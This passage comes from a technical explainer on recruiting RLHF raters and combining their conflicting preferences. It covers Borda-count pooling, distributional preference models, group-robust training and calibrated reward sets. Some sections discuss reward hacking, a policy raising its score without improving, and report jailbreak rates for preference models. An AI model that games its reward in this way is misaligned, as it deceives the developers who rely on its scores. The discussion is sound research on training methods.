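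Cohen and colleagues offer a theoretical alternative, which replaces the principle "don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "don't do anything I mightn't do". Uncertainty about whether the trusted person would take an action then counts against it. In the example, the policy would have to avoid the harmful action because the person might well not take it. A policy that followed the new principle strictly would also have to avoid many harmless actions that the person might not have chosen, including some of the improvements that preference training is meant to produce.

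## Recruiting a varied pool of raters

A KL penalty doesn't affect pool error, so a developer has to reduce that error by changing who the raters are. Part of it comes from chance, since a small group may happen to have unusual tastes, and hiring more people helps with this part. The rest comes from recruiting people who differ systematically from the intended population, which a developer can't fix by hiring more of the same people.

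### What more raters can fix

Suppose a developer wants to know how strongly people prefer one style of answer to another, on some numerical scale. The developer picks m raters at random from the intended population, and each gives n labels. Raters' average opinions differ from one another with variance σ_b², and each rater's labels vary around that rater's own average with variance σ_w². The variance of the pool's mean is

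$$\frac{\sigma_b^2}{m} + \frac{\sigma_w^2}{mn}.$$

The second term depends on the total number of labels, but the first depends only on the number of people.

With 10,000 labels, a between-rater variance of 1 and a within-rater variance of 4, the variance of the average label depends on the number of raters. If 10 raters give 1,000 labels each, it is 1/10 + 4/10,000 = 0.1004. If 500 raters give 20 labels each, it is 1/500 + 4/10,000 = 0.0024. The typical error falls from 0.32 to 0.05 with the same number of labels.

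If every rater also leans 0.5 points in the same direction, the expected squared error is 0.3504 with ten raters and 0.2524 with five hundred, so having fifty times as many raters reduces it by only 28%. Recruiting elsewhere can help if the lean is peculiar to people who sign up for rating work, but not if nearly everyone has it.

The variances depend on the topic. On explanations of arithmetic, raters may differ so little that ten careful people are enough, while on religion or family life the between-rater variance will probably dominate. A developer can estimate both variances in a pilot by having a few dozen people rate the same items, then rate some of them again later.

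A pool is effectively smaller when some raters label more than others. If rater i gives a share pᵢ of the labels, the first term becomes σ_b² times the sum of the squared shares. *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?* (Geva, Goldberg and Berant, 2019) examined three datasets that crowdworkers had written to test language understanding. In one, OpenBookQA, 84 people wrote 5,457 science questions, but one person wrote 24% of them and five people wrote more than half. By this formula, the 84 writers are equivalent to at most 12 who contribute equally.

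Geva and colleagues then tested whether a model trained on some people's questions could answer other people's. They trained BERT, a language model, on questions from all but five contributors and compared its accuracy on those five people's questions with its accuracy on a random test set of the same size. On OpenBookQA, accuracy on the five contributors' questions was 12 to 23 percentage points lower in all five tests. On the other two datasets, it was lower in about half the tests, by up to 10 points on CommonsenseQA and 5 on MNLI.

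The unseen questions might simply have been harder. To check, the researchers moved 10% to 30% of a prolific contributor's questions into the training data. On OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA, accuracy on that person's remaining questions rose by 10 to 20 points, so the model had mainly been unfamiliar with how that person wrote. On MNLI, which has 380 contributors and about 400,000 examples, accuracy barely changed.

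These people wrote text, which reveals more about a person than choosing between two answers does, so the effect is probably smaller in preference data. It could still matter where raters also write the prompts, as they did for PRISM, the dataset of judgments from 75 countries.

### Whose preferences, and which differences

A pool of raters can be representative only of a particular population, so the developer has to choose that population first. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (Xu, Santosh and Plank, 2025) compares building a preference dataset to running a survey, and recommends defining the target population before recruiting anyone. Current users are a natural choice for judging a chatbot's tone, but they leave out people who might use it if it suited them better. A few experts are likely to judge medical or legal accuracy better than a cross-section of the public.

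For InstructGPT, OpenAI instead hired about 40 contractors, according to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). It used a screening test to find people who were sensitive to the preferences of different demographic groups and good at spotting harmful output. The contractors had to infer what the user wanted. This approach needs far fewer raters, but it depends on how well they can guess other people's preferences.

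Instructions matter as much as recruitment. If all raters apply the same detailed rubric, their ratings will mostly reflect the rubric, however varied the pool is. Raters for Community Alignment, a dataset from Meta, had instructions to rely only on their own opinions.

The next decision is which differences between people to sample. The survey behind Community Alignment suggests that country, an obvious candidate, can matter less than expected. For *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025), the polling company YouGov recruited 3,000 people in each of the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. The samples matched each country's adult population on age, gender, education and region, and in the United States also on race.

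Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts, such as a request for help with public speaking, and chose among four answers to each. One was a default answer from Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta. The other three differed on a dimension of values, with one answer at each end and one in between. For most prompts, the dimension was one of two from the World Values Survey, a long-running international study. The first runs from religious and traditional values to secular and rational ones, and the second from emphasizing economic and physical security to emphasizing self-expression.

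On these dimensions, people varied much more within countries than between them. A developer who recruited similar city-dwelling graduates in five countries could therefore miss most of the variation. But the prompts were about everyday tasks, and country may matter more for questions about local politics or customs.

A developer who already has some data can test whether a difference between raters matters by training a preference model without one group and checking how well it predicts that group's choices. If a model trained without older raters predicts their choices as well as those of younger raters who were also left out of training, recruiting more older people is not urgent.

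### Quotas and random samples

A random sample would, on average, match the population on every trait, including those nobody thought to measure. But developers rarely have a list of the population to draw from, and many people would decline to take part, so in practice developers recruit volunteers through online platforms and set quotas.

Quotas help mainly by removing systematic error. Suppose half the intended population is under 35, but 75% of a platform's raters are, and younger people rate informal answers one point higher than older people do. The pool's mean rating for those answers will be 0.25 points too high, whether the pool has 50 raters or 5,000. An age quota corrects this if the older people on the platform resemble older people in general. Quotas reduce chance error less. If countries account for a tenth of the between-rater variance in the earlier example, then with 500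 raters, country quotas lower that variance's contribution from 0.0020 to 0.0018.

Filling quotas is difficult even with a large budget. For Community Alignment, Zhang and colleagues collected 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 people in the same five countries. They wanted raters who matched each country's users of generative AI, but 69% of the raters in India were men. People over 55 struggled with the rating software and often needed help by video call. Education was the hardest trait to balance, partly because every rater had to know some English. The researchers recruited again, focusing on underrepresented groups, and then selected a subset of 2,215 people who roughly matched their targets for age, gender and ethnicity. PRISM's equivalent subset has 473 people, all from the United States and the United Kingdom.

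Balancing a pool of raters on some traits does not correct imbalances in others. In the American part of Community Alignment, 33% of raters described themselves as left-leaning and 17% as right-leaning. In the balanced subset, the figures were 34% and 15%. At least three quarters of that subset had a degree or other post-secondary qualification, and only 9% had no education beyond secondary school.

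Xu and colleagues also suggest giving more weight to raters from underrepresented groups instead of discarding raters. Weighting makes the estimate noisier. If 50 of 500 raters are over 55 and the target is 150 raters in that age group, each of the 50 must count three times and everyone else about 0.78 times. The weighted pool is then about as precise as 346 equally weighted raters. Weighting also can't help if a group is missing altogether, such as people who speak no English.

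### How many labels per person and per item

Recruiting and training each person costs money beyond the pay for labels. If this overhead equals the price of c labels, the most accurate use of a fixed budget is to collect

$$n = \sqrt{c\,\frac{\sigma_w^2}{\sigma_b^2}}$$

labels from each rater. With the variances used above and an overhead of 25 labels, each person should give only 10. The median PRISM rater made 19 comparisons and the median Community Alignment rater 67. The dataset that Bai and colleagues collected for Anthropic's assistant has 169,352 comparisons from 115 people, or almost 1,500 each on average, and a core group of 28 supplied most of them. There are good reasons to go above the formula's answer, since studying individual tastes takes many labels from each person, but 1,500 is hard to justify if the aim is variety.

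Rater pay for Community Alignment ranged from \$28 to \$90 an hour, depending on country and education. If a comparison took three minutes, 10,000 of them would cost between \$14,000 and \$45,000, not counting recruitment, translation and audits. Each rater also had to complete ten practice tasks, an overhead that grows with the number of raters.

Choosing how many people rate each item involves a similar trade-off. In PRISM and in Anthropic's data, only one person rated the answers to each prompt. This covers the most prompts for the money, but researchers can't tell whether an unexpected choice was a mistake or a widely held view. In DICES, a dataset that Aroyo and colleagues published in 2023, several people rated each conversation, though only for safety. These raters came from a wide range of backgrounds, so researchers can compare how different groups judge the same conversation.

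Community Alignment combines the two approaches. Raters wrote many of the prompts, but 2,582 prompts have judgments from at least ten people. Ten raters are enough to find large disagreements but not small minorities. If 10% of people hold some view, there is a 35% chance that none of ten random raters shares it. With 30 raters, the chance falls to 4%. A developer could sensibly collect one judgment for most prompts and 30 or more for a few hundred on which opinions are likely to differ. The developer should store each judgment with an anonymous rater number, because they can't recover the variances or the shares from averages.

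### Checking attention without removing disagreement

Some raters click without reading, and a developer needs to find them. Removing everyone who often disagrees with the majority would also remove people with minority tastes, whom the developer deliberately recruited. Xu and colleagues cite an analysis of two preference datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, in which raters disagreed on more than 30% of examples. Error alone explained fewer than a quarter of these disagreements.

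A better check uses questions whose answers don't depend on taste. In one of the tests for Community Alignment, the prompt asked for a school science essay. One response was an essay, and the others were about a Mediterranean cruise, a recipe and a joke. Zhang and colleagues removed anyone who failed two or more such tests. Someone who clicks at random among four answers passes a single test a quarter of the time, so one test is not enough. With five tests, the same rule would catch 98% of random clickers and remove 0.4% of attentive people who fail a given test 2% of the time.

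The project also asked raters to explain many of their choices in writing and had auditors grade the explanations. Across all checks, it removed more than 350 people. Written explanations expose careless rating, but they had to be in English, so poor grades may partly have reflected poor English. *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lodoen and Orchard, 2025) reports that Anthropic chose early raters for their writing skill, believing that good writers would judge answers better. They may, but selecting for writing skill makes the pool less like the public.

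The evidence that strict selection produces more consistent raters is weak. OpenAI's screened contractors agreed with one another on 72.6% of comparisons. A second group from the same suppliers, which had not taken the screening test, agreed on 77.3%. The test may have improved judgment in other ways, and high agreement can mean that raters share a bias.

A newer problem is that raters can ask a chatbot which answer to choose. Zhang and colleagues removed people they suspected of writing their explanations with AI, but raters who only click on an answer leave fewer traces of AI use. Such raters can undo much of the benefit of a large pool. If 100 of 500 raters submit the same chatbot's ratings, and those ratings differ from the population's average by one point, the pool's mean is off by 0.2 points. The squared error is 0.04, about 17 times the variance of the mean for an honest pool of 500.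 Most attention tests will not catch these raters, because a chatbot can easily recognize a science essay.

### Giving raters real alternatives

Raters can express a preference only if the answers in front of them differ in the relevant way. Zhang and colleagues put their survey's prompts to 21 language models and had GPT-4o place each answer on the two dimensions of values. GPT-4o's placements matched existing human labels 80–91% of the time. In English, all 21 models gave mostly secular answers that emphasized self-expression. Only 41% of participants' scores fell within the models' range. The other 59% were more traditional or more concerned with security than any model's.

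The survey probably overstates this gap. Its main analysis left out every case where a participant chose the default Llama answer, which excluded some people whom existing models already satisfied. Each participant's scores also rest on only about 14 choices across both dimensions, so some of the spread between people is due to chance. But all 21 models fell on the same side of the average participant, which chance would not explain.

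When the researchers drew sets of four answers from one model in the usual way, only 15% of the sets contained a traditional answer, averaged across models. Even a pool with many religious raters could not have chosen a traditional answer in the other 85%. Raising the sampling temperature, which makes a model's choice of words more random, did not reliably help. Asking the model to write four answers at once that "represent diverse values" raised the share of sets with a traditional answer to 60%.

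The researchers then tested whether a model could learn a preference from such sets. They used GPT-4o as a simulated rater that always chose the more traditional answer, and trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with DPO on its choices. With ordinary answers from a single model, the trained model's answers were more traditional than the original's in 49% of comparisons, no better than chance. This rose to 56% with PRISM's answers, which came from 21 different models, and to 81% with the deliberately varied answers. The simulated rater applied the same preference each time, so the difference came from the answers it was given. For a developer with a limited budget, varying the answers may therefore be a better first step than doubling the number of raters.

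Varied answers may also reduce the need for a KL penalty. When the researchers used GRPO instead of DPO, some models trained on PRISM's answers collapsed into replying "no" to almost everything unless the penalty was strong. For the 8-billion-parameter model, they used β = 0.4 with PRISM's answers and β = 0.1 with the varied ones. They chose these values to prevent collapse and did not compare penalties systematically, so the evidence is only suggestive.

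Prompting a model for diverse values produces answers it would seldom give otherwise, so the data can cover its default answers as thinly as in the failures that Rashidinejad and Tian describe. In Community Alignment, raters chose among three varied answers and one default answer in the first turn of each conversation, which is a reasonable compromise.

### Raters to hold back for testing

Developers should choose the raters for the test set before collecting data, and keep all their judgments out of training, as Geva and colleagues recommend for any dataset that people write. If these raters also write prompts, their prompts should stay out too. OpenAI had such a test group for InstructGPT, but recruited it from the same suppliers as the training group. Tests with such a group can show whether a model has overfitted to forty individuals, but provide little evidence of whether the model suits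 the public.

In the test group, having many raters matters more than having many labels from each. If a preference model predicts 70% of choices correctly on average, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points between raters, a test with 20 raters making 50 comparisons each has a standard error of 2.6 points. With 100 raters making 10 comparisons each, the standard error falls to 1.7 points. If the training pool missed its quotas, recruiting the test group separately, for example through a polling company, gives a more trustworthy result.

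### What developers disclose about their raters

Outsiders can rarely check any of this. OpenAI described InstructGPT's contractors in some detail in 2022. Lodoen and Orchard report secondhand that about half of OpenAI's early raters were Filipino or Bangladeshi and that Anthropic's were largely white. According to a 2025 analysis by Chalkidis, cited by Xu and colleagues, the developers of major models virtually stopped describing their raters' backgrounds and training after 2022.

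*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no questions about their leading models. Twelve questions concern how a company obtained its data, including one on how it pays the people who produce data, where they live and what protections they have. On these twelve questions, OpenAI scored 8% for o3, Anthropic 25% for Claude 4, and Google and Meta 33% each. Mistral and xAI scored zero, so neither published enough about its data workers to earn the point. IBM scored 100%, which suggests disclosure is possible, at least for a company that sells mainly to businesses.

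Most of the twelve questions concern other data, such as web pages and licensed text, so a low score does not prove that a company disclosed nothing about its raters. The scores also cover models from the first half of 2025, and companies may have published more since. Even a perfect score would not show that a pool was varied, because none of the questions covers raters' age, education or politics. To judge that, an outsider would need to know which population the developer had in mind, how many people rated, what share of the labels came from the busiest raters, and whether raters followed a rubric or their own taste.

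## Combining ratings that disagree

Raters can match the intended population perfectly and still disagree about which answer is better. The preference model gives each answer one score, so training has to combine their conflicting ratings into a single number. Developers often rely on the default training loss to do this, and it gives some people's views much less influence than one might expect.

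### What pooled training computes

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, worked out how ordinary Bradley–Terry training combines the judgments of people who disagree. They proved that it ranks responses by Borda count, a long-established voting rule. If p(a, b) is the share of raters who prefer response a to response b, and A is the set of possible responses to a prompt, the Borda count of a is

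$$\mathrm{BC}(a) = \frac{1}{|A|} \sum_{b \in A} p(a,b).$$

This is the average share of the vote that a wins when raters compare it with each response in turn. (A comparison with itself counts as one half.)

The reason is fairly simple. At the best fit, the wins that the scores predict for each response must add up to the wins it actually gets:

$$\sum_{b} \sigma\big(r(a) - r(b)\big) = \sum_{b} p(a,b).$$

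The left side increases with r(a), so a response that wins more often gets a higher score. The theorem assumes unlimited data, a preference model flexible enough to give any response any score, and comparisons spread evenly over all pairs. If developers instead draw both responses from the reference model, the same argument gives an average that weights common responses more heavily.

Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the problem with a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. The company asks users whether they want to hear about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Suppose 80% of users don't need the grant and lose 1 point of benefit from reading about it, while the other 20% gain 10 points. Mentioning the grant then produces an average gain of 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 10 = 1.2 points. But 80% of raters prefer the answer without it, so the best-fitting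 score difference is ln(0.2/0.8) ≈ −1.4, which favours leaving it out. The difference would be the same if the grant were worth 1,000 points to each student who needed it.

Even a perfectly representative pool produces this result, so better recruitment would not change it. A choice between two answers does not record how much each person gains or loses. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always use such choices alone to rank answers correctly by average benefit, even with unlimited data.

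They also describe a case where pooled training gets this ranking right. In that case, raters' individual deviations from the average follow the same distribution for every response and are independent from one response to another. This assumption is plausible when raters differ because of random misjudgment, but it fails for the grant, where opinions vary far more on one answer than on the other.

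Ranking by average benefit could let a few people with extreme preferences outweigh everyone else. Borda count limits their influence because it uses only the order in which each person ranks the responses. Whether ignoring the strength of preferences is a fault depends on whether the strong preferences come from students who need money for college or from people who want the chatbot to insult their neighbours.

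Borda count also makes the ranking of two responses depend on which other responses are in the data. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses: a blunt answer, a gentle answer and a refusal. Sixty percent of raters rank them in that order. The other 40% put the gentle answer first, the refusal second and the blunt answer last. The blunt answer wins 60% of votes against each alternative. The gentle answer wins 40% against the blunt answer and 100% against the refusal, for an average of 70%. Pooled training therefore gives the gentle answer the highest score, although most raters prefer the blunt one. If the data contained no refusals, the blunt answer would score highest.

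This gives raters a reason to misreport their preferences. People who want the blunt answer can help it win by claiming to prefer the refusal to the gentle answer. If slightly more than a third of them do so, the gentle answer's average falls below 60% and the blunt answer wins. Paid contractors have little reason to do this, but users whose feedback trains a product they rely on have more, especially if they can organize.

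### Noise, taste and values

When raters disagree only because they sometimes make mistakes, collecting more votes brings the combined result closer to what careful raters would choose. But if they want different things, more votes only give a more precise estimate of how many raters hold each preference.

Asking the same raters again helps to distinguish these cases. Suppose 60% of raters choose one of two answers. If each rater is choosing at random with those odds, they will repeat their choice only 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of the time. If instead 60% have a stable preference for that answer and 40% for the other, nearly all of them will repeat their choice.

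Repeated ratings cannot show why people have stable preferences. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025; not the Community Alignment team) examined the reasons using MultiPref and HelpSteer2, the two datasets behind the earlier finding that error alone explains fewer than a quarter of disagreements. Four people had judged each pair of answers in MultiPref, and three to five in HelpSteer2. After setting aside pairs where raters had at most slight preferences, they found opposing choices in 39% of MultiPref and 24% of HelpSteer2.

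They then read samples of these pairs and assigned one or more causes to each:

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| Prompt open to several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical difficulty | 10% | 10% |
| Errors in the answers | 14% | 24% |

Many disagreements in MultiPref also concerned refusals, such as whether to refuse a request or how to word the refusal. The researchers judged the causes of disagreement themselves, and they agreed only moderately when they labelled the same examples independently.

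Few of these disagreements are about moral or political values. When someone asks whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, some raters want 356 words of advice and others want 53. A developer could settle that by letting users choose how long answers should be. When the whole prompt is "Pretend you are a postgresql server", asking the user what they want would settle more than polling more raters. Disagreement about whether to answer a dangerous question is harder to settle, because the answer can affect people other than the user.

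A forced choice can also make a disagreement look sharper than it is. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 20 Malaysians to judge answers to questions about local life, such as language at work and religion. Each of the 107 prompts had three answers, and three people each marked every answer as acceptable or not. Participants accepted more than one answer 70% of the time. If raters who split 60 to 40 between two answers would be happy with either, choosing the less popular one does little harm.

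The main result from Chua and colleagues gives no evidence of shared cultural viewpoints. For 79% of prompts, at least two answers were each acceptable to at least two of the three raters. Chua and colleagues argue that training towards a single winner would discard answers that are valid from different cultural viewpoints. But participants accepted 65% of all answers, and if each judgment had been an independent random draw with that probability, about 80% of prompts would have had two or more such answers.

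The participants' written explanations are better evidence. One rejected winner explained the tension between Malay as the national language and the habits of private companies, and raters said they accepted it for that reason. However, the examples are few, and the researchers chose them. They also did not train a preference model, which would give the runner-up a somewhat lower score instead of discarding it. The question format is the useful part for a developer, because asking raters whether each answer is acceptable, as well as which is better, takes little extra effort and identifies disagreements that hardly matter.

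### Majority votes and separate ratings

When several people judge the same pair, developers often keep only the majority's choice. This works well for correcting mistakes. If three raters each identify the better answer 70% of the time, their majority does so 78% of the time. But when raters have different preferences, keeping only the majority's choice exaggerates the majority's lead. In the grant example, majorities of three random raters would reject the grant answer 90% of the time, and majorities of eleven would reject it 99% of the time. The best-fitting score difference would grow from 1.4 points to 2.2 and then to 4.4 without any change in the raters' preferences.

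Keeping every rating as a separate training example avoids this exaggeration. The preference model then fits the share of raters who chose each answer, and training on the shares themselves has the same effect. But this loses the majority vote's protection against mistakes, so careless votes pull the scores of good and bad answers closer together. The model also still ranks answers by Borda count, so the students who need the grant still lose.

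*Diverging Preferences* compared training on majority labels with training on all ratings, using preference models built on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Using all ratings reduced the average score differences but did not make the models more accurate. On MultiPref, accuracy against individual raters' choices was 66.3% with majority labels and 64.8% with all ratings, and on HelpSteer2 it was 68.3% and 67.8%. Neither version could identify contested pairs by giving them smaller score differences. A small difference could mean that everyone finds two answers about equally good or that raters have strong but opposite preferences, and a single score for each answer cannot distinguish these cases.

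Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested how the method of combining ratings affects the trained policy in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany, who each rated five responses to gender-related prompts. Participants scored each response for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness on five-point scales, giving 27,375 ratings in total. The responses came from an uncensored model, which was sometimes instructed to answer as a believer in patriarchy or as an empathetic person to show raters a wide range of views. On average, about three people rated each response, and their ratings differed in 85% of cases.

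Some differences followed demographic lines. Men's odds of giving a higher toxicity rating were 18% lower than women's. Black participants' odds of giving a higher rating for emotional awareness were 44% higher than white participants', and conservatives' odds were 27% higher than liberals'. (These are differences in odds, so they do not mean that the average ratings differed by the same percentages.)

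Ali and colleagues then used DPO to train seven open models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, and found that the choice of raters had a small but measurable effect. GPT-4o-mini scored the toxicity of the models' answers from 0 to 1, and models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower than models trained on men's. On emotional awareness, models trained on liberals' ratings scored 0.049 higher than those trained on conservatives', and models trained on white participants' ratings scored 0.046 higher than those trained on Black participants'.

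The method of combining ratings made a larger difference. The table shows the average change in toxicity from the untrained models, with the approximate number of toxicity labels available to each method:

| Method | Labels | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| Keep all ratings | 5,475 | −0.242 |
| Average the ratings | 1,761 | −0.229 |
| Majority vote | 1,761 | −0.158 |
| Keep one person's rating | 1,761 | −0.146 |
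| Keep only unanimous ratings | about 260 | −0.039 |

Keeping all ratings reduced toxicity by 53% more than majority voting did. Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement among raters is useful information and that suppressing it weakens training.

The comparison does not establish this, because the training sets were probably unequal. Keeping all ratings left about three times as many labels as voting did, and requiring unanimity left far fewer than voting. The paper does not report how many training pairs each method produced, so readers cannot correct for the difference. The same problem affects its finding that five-point scales reduced toxicity by 22% more than binary ones, since the binary version dropped all neutral ratings.

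Averaging is a fairer comparison with majority voting because both leave one label per response. It achieved almost the same reduction as keeping every rating, which suggests that the number of labels was not the main reason voting did badly. Averaging also discards the disagreement between raters, keeping only the mean. A more likely explanation is that voting works poorly with three raters and five categories. Ties must have been common, and the researchers broke them at random, so the "majority" was often one person's rating. This would explain why voting did little better than using a single rater.

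Toxicity reduction also does not measure reward hacking. DPO has no separate preference model whose score could rise while quality fell, and the researchers did not track true quality as training continued. A policy that learned to give bland, evasive answers would have scored well on toxicity. Lower toxicity does not show that a policy represents its raters better, either. If many raters considered a response harmless, the policy that best reflected their views would not be the least toxic one. The results do support checking how a dataset's labels were combined before drawing conclusions about its raters.

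### Predicting a range of scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional preference learning, which predicts a range of scores for each response. In one version, the preference model outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, and training minimizes

$$-\log \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_w - \mu_l}{\sqrt{\sigma_w^2 + \sigma_l^2}}\right),$$

where w is the preferred response, l is the other one, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A second version predicts a probability for each of several fixed score levels. In both, the spread is meant to capture disagreement that would remain with unlimited data, as opposed to uncertainty from having too few comparisons.

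A developer can then make the policy cautious by training it on a low point of the range instead of the mean. For example, suppose one answer has a mean score of 2 with a standard deviation of 0.5, and another has a mean of 3 with a standard deviation of 2. The second has the higher mean, but its score at the first percentile is −1.7, compared with 0.8 for the first, so a cautious policy would give the first answer.

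The researchers tested this on Anthropic's comparison data, in which some raters had chosen the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. They hid which instruction applied to each comparison. They then looked at jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer, and counted how often the preference model scored a harmful answer above a safe one:

| Preference model | Harmful answer scored higher | Accuracy on helpfulness |
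|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, helpfulness data only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Ordinary, harmlessness data only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Ordinary, both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Score levels, both, using the mean | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Score levels, both, using the first percentile | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The cautious version nearly halved the jailbreak rate of the ordinary combined model, from 25.1% to 13.4%, but its accuracy on helpfulness was two percentage points lower. The gain came from the caution, since the same model did worse than the ordinary one when the researchers used its mean instead. The version with a mean and standard deviation reduced the jailbreak rate less, to 20.3%.

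These numbers describe the preference model's choices between given pairs of answers. Siththaranjan and colleagues did not train a policy against the cautious scores. Such a policy might have found answers for which the model predicted too narrow a range of scores. The hidden disagreement also came from two different sets of instructions, which is probably easier to detect than disagreement between people following the same instructions.

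*Diverging Preferences* tested that harder case. The original method with a mean and standard deviation predicted raters' choices 53% of the time on MultiPref and 57% on HelpSteer2, little better than guessing. A revised version used ties and the strength of each preference, and allowed for people's tendency to give similar scores to similar answers. It did as well as ordinary preference models, at 66% and 68%. Given one contested pair and one pair on which raters agreed, the revised version identified the contested one 62% of the time on MultiPref and 58% on HelpSteer2, where guessing would get 50%. On HelpSteer2, a model that predicted the distribution of raters' scores on a five-point scale reached 65%.

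That is too unreliable for deciding individual cases, but it may be good enough for finding prompts that deserve a closer look. Zhang and colleagues used the five-point model to pick the 50 most divisive prompts from WildBench, a benchmark in which a language model judges the answers. On 21 of them, some models had complied with the request and others had refused, and the judge favoured compliance every time. A developer who had chosen to have its model refuse such requests would have lost points.

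Caution also has a drawback in the grant example. Mentioning the grant is 1 point worse for most users, so the first percentile of its benefit is −1, compared with 0 for omitting it. A cautious policy would therefore omit it. In effect, any group larger than 1% of raters can veto an answer it dislikes, however much others gain. This makes sense for answers that might cause serious harm, but for ordinary questions it favours answers that nobody objects to.

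### Protecting the worst-off group

Another approach is to judge a policy by the group it serves worst. MaxMin-RLHF, which Chakraborty and colleagues proposed in 2024, first sorts raters into groups with similar preferences. It does so by fitting a preference model to each group, reassigning raters according to which model best predicts their choices, and repeating. It then trains the policy to maximize the lowest of the groups' average scores, with the usual KL penalty:

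$$\max_\pi\ \min_g\ \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r_g(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}),$$

where $r_g$ is the preference model for group g.

This objective requires comparing groups' scores, but Bradley–Terry training does not make them comparable because the scores have no fixed zero point. In the grant example, suppose richer students start at 10 points of wellbeing and poorer students at 0. The worst-off group has 0 points if the policy leaves out the grant and 9 if it mentions it, so the policy should mention it. But if the developer measures each group's change from the answer without the grant information, the worst result is 0 when the policy leaves out the grant and −1 when it mentions it, so under the same objective the policy should leave it out.

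Group-robust preference optimization, from Ramesh and colleagues (2024), avoids the arbitrary zero point by comparing training losses. It computes a loss such as DPO's for each known group and gives more weight to groups with high losses as training proceeds. If the richer students all want one answer and the poorer students all want the other, the higher of the two groups' losses is lowest when the policy favours neither answer more than the reference model does. This holds whether the poorer students make up 20% of users or 1%.

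Ignoring group size protects minorities, but it can also make results much worse for the majority in order to improve them slightly for a few people. A group can also have a high loss because its members disagree with each other, rather than because it has been neglected. A group that is evenly split on every comparison cannot have an average loss below 0.69, while a group that splits 90 to 10 can reach 0.33. The training would therefore keep giving weight to the divided group even when its loss could not fall any further.

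Both methods also depend on how raters are divided into groups. Participants in Ali and colleagues' study disagreed a good deal within every demographic group the researchers checked. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance, agreement on toxicity ranged from 0.33 among conservatives to 0.44 among Black participants. Protecting the average member of a group may do little for its dissenters, and dividing groups further leaves fewer comparisons for each preference model.

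### Several preference models that match the split

Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, avoid both groups and a single compromise score. They train several preference models, each with a weight, so that the models divide in the same proportions as people do. If 70% of raters prefer one answer, models with about 70% of the total weight should score it higher. Writing p for the share of people and $\hat{p}$ for the weighted share of models, the set is ε-pairwise calibrated if

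$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat{p} - p)^2\big] \le \varepsilon,$$

averaged over prompts and pairs of the starting model's responses.

A fairly small set of preference models can be enough to estimate what share of a population favours an answer, whatever the population's size. If we picked k people at random and built an exact model of each person's preferences, the share of models favouring the answer would have a variance of p(1 − p)/k, where p is the share of the population that favours it. This variance is at most 1/(4k), so with 25 models the expected squared error would be at most 0.01, a typical error of 10 percentage points or less.

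Nobody has complete preferences for 25 people, so the researchers use an approximate method. They fit the first model to the observed vote shares, fit the next to the remaining error, and adjust the weights after adding each model. The method needs several votes on each pair but no record of who cast them.

Halpern and colleagues built sets of up to eight models on four datasets, including MultiPref and HelpSteer2. On new prompts, sets of two to four models often matched the vote shares better than any single model whose preference was counted entirely for one answer or the other, and the gains levelled off at about six models. This baseline is easier to beat than it sounds, because the comparison ignores the vote share that an ordinary Bradley–Terry model predicts for each pair. The advantage of a set is that a developer can train a separate policy against each model. Halpern and colleagues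 did not do this, but they ranked 100 sampled answers to each of 50 prompts with every model and found that the rankings differed.

A developer with several policies can show users several answers, let them pick a policy, or choose one at random for each request. In the grant example, if one policy in five mentions the grant and the system picks at random, only a fifth of the students who need the information will get it, and the average gain is 0.2 × 1.2 = 0.24 points. If students can choose the policy that suits them, those who need the information get it and nobody else has to read it, so the average gain is 2 points. Letting students choose is better than giving everyone the same answer, but a single policy that first asked students about their finances would be too.

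The method takes more compute to train and run than a single policy, and matching the split among raters does not make any of the preference models harder to exploit. The method can also reproduce views that a developer should not serve to anyone. Halpern and colleagues prove that developers can remove models with extreme views while limiting the loss of calibration, but the guarantee is too loose to be useful where raters are deeply divided. For highly contested questions, they suggest that a neutral answer or a refusal may be safer.

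Vote shares also don't show whether the same people hold two preferences. If half of raters prefer short answers and half prefer formal ones, these may be the same people or entirely different people, and the shares would be identical. A calibrated set might therefore contain a short, formal policy and a long, casual one when most users want some other combination. Learning which preferences go together requires collecting several judgments from each person or asking raters to rank more than two answers at once.

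## Does variety among judges reduce reward hacking?

Developers recruit varied raters mainly to reduce pool error, but variety might also reduce reward hacking. If judges make different mistakes, a response that fools one of them will not fool them all, so it should be harder for a policy to raise its score without improving. The judges can be people or preference models, but nearly all the experiments vary the models, so they are only indirect evidence about raters.

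### Why the errors have to differ

Suppose each of five judges overrates 10% of bad responses. If their mistakes are independent, all five overrate the same bad response once in 100,000 cases. If half of each judge's mistakes instead come from a shared weakness, such as overrating long answers, all five overrate the same bad response in about 5% of cases. Adding more judges with the same weakness does not lower that figure.

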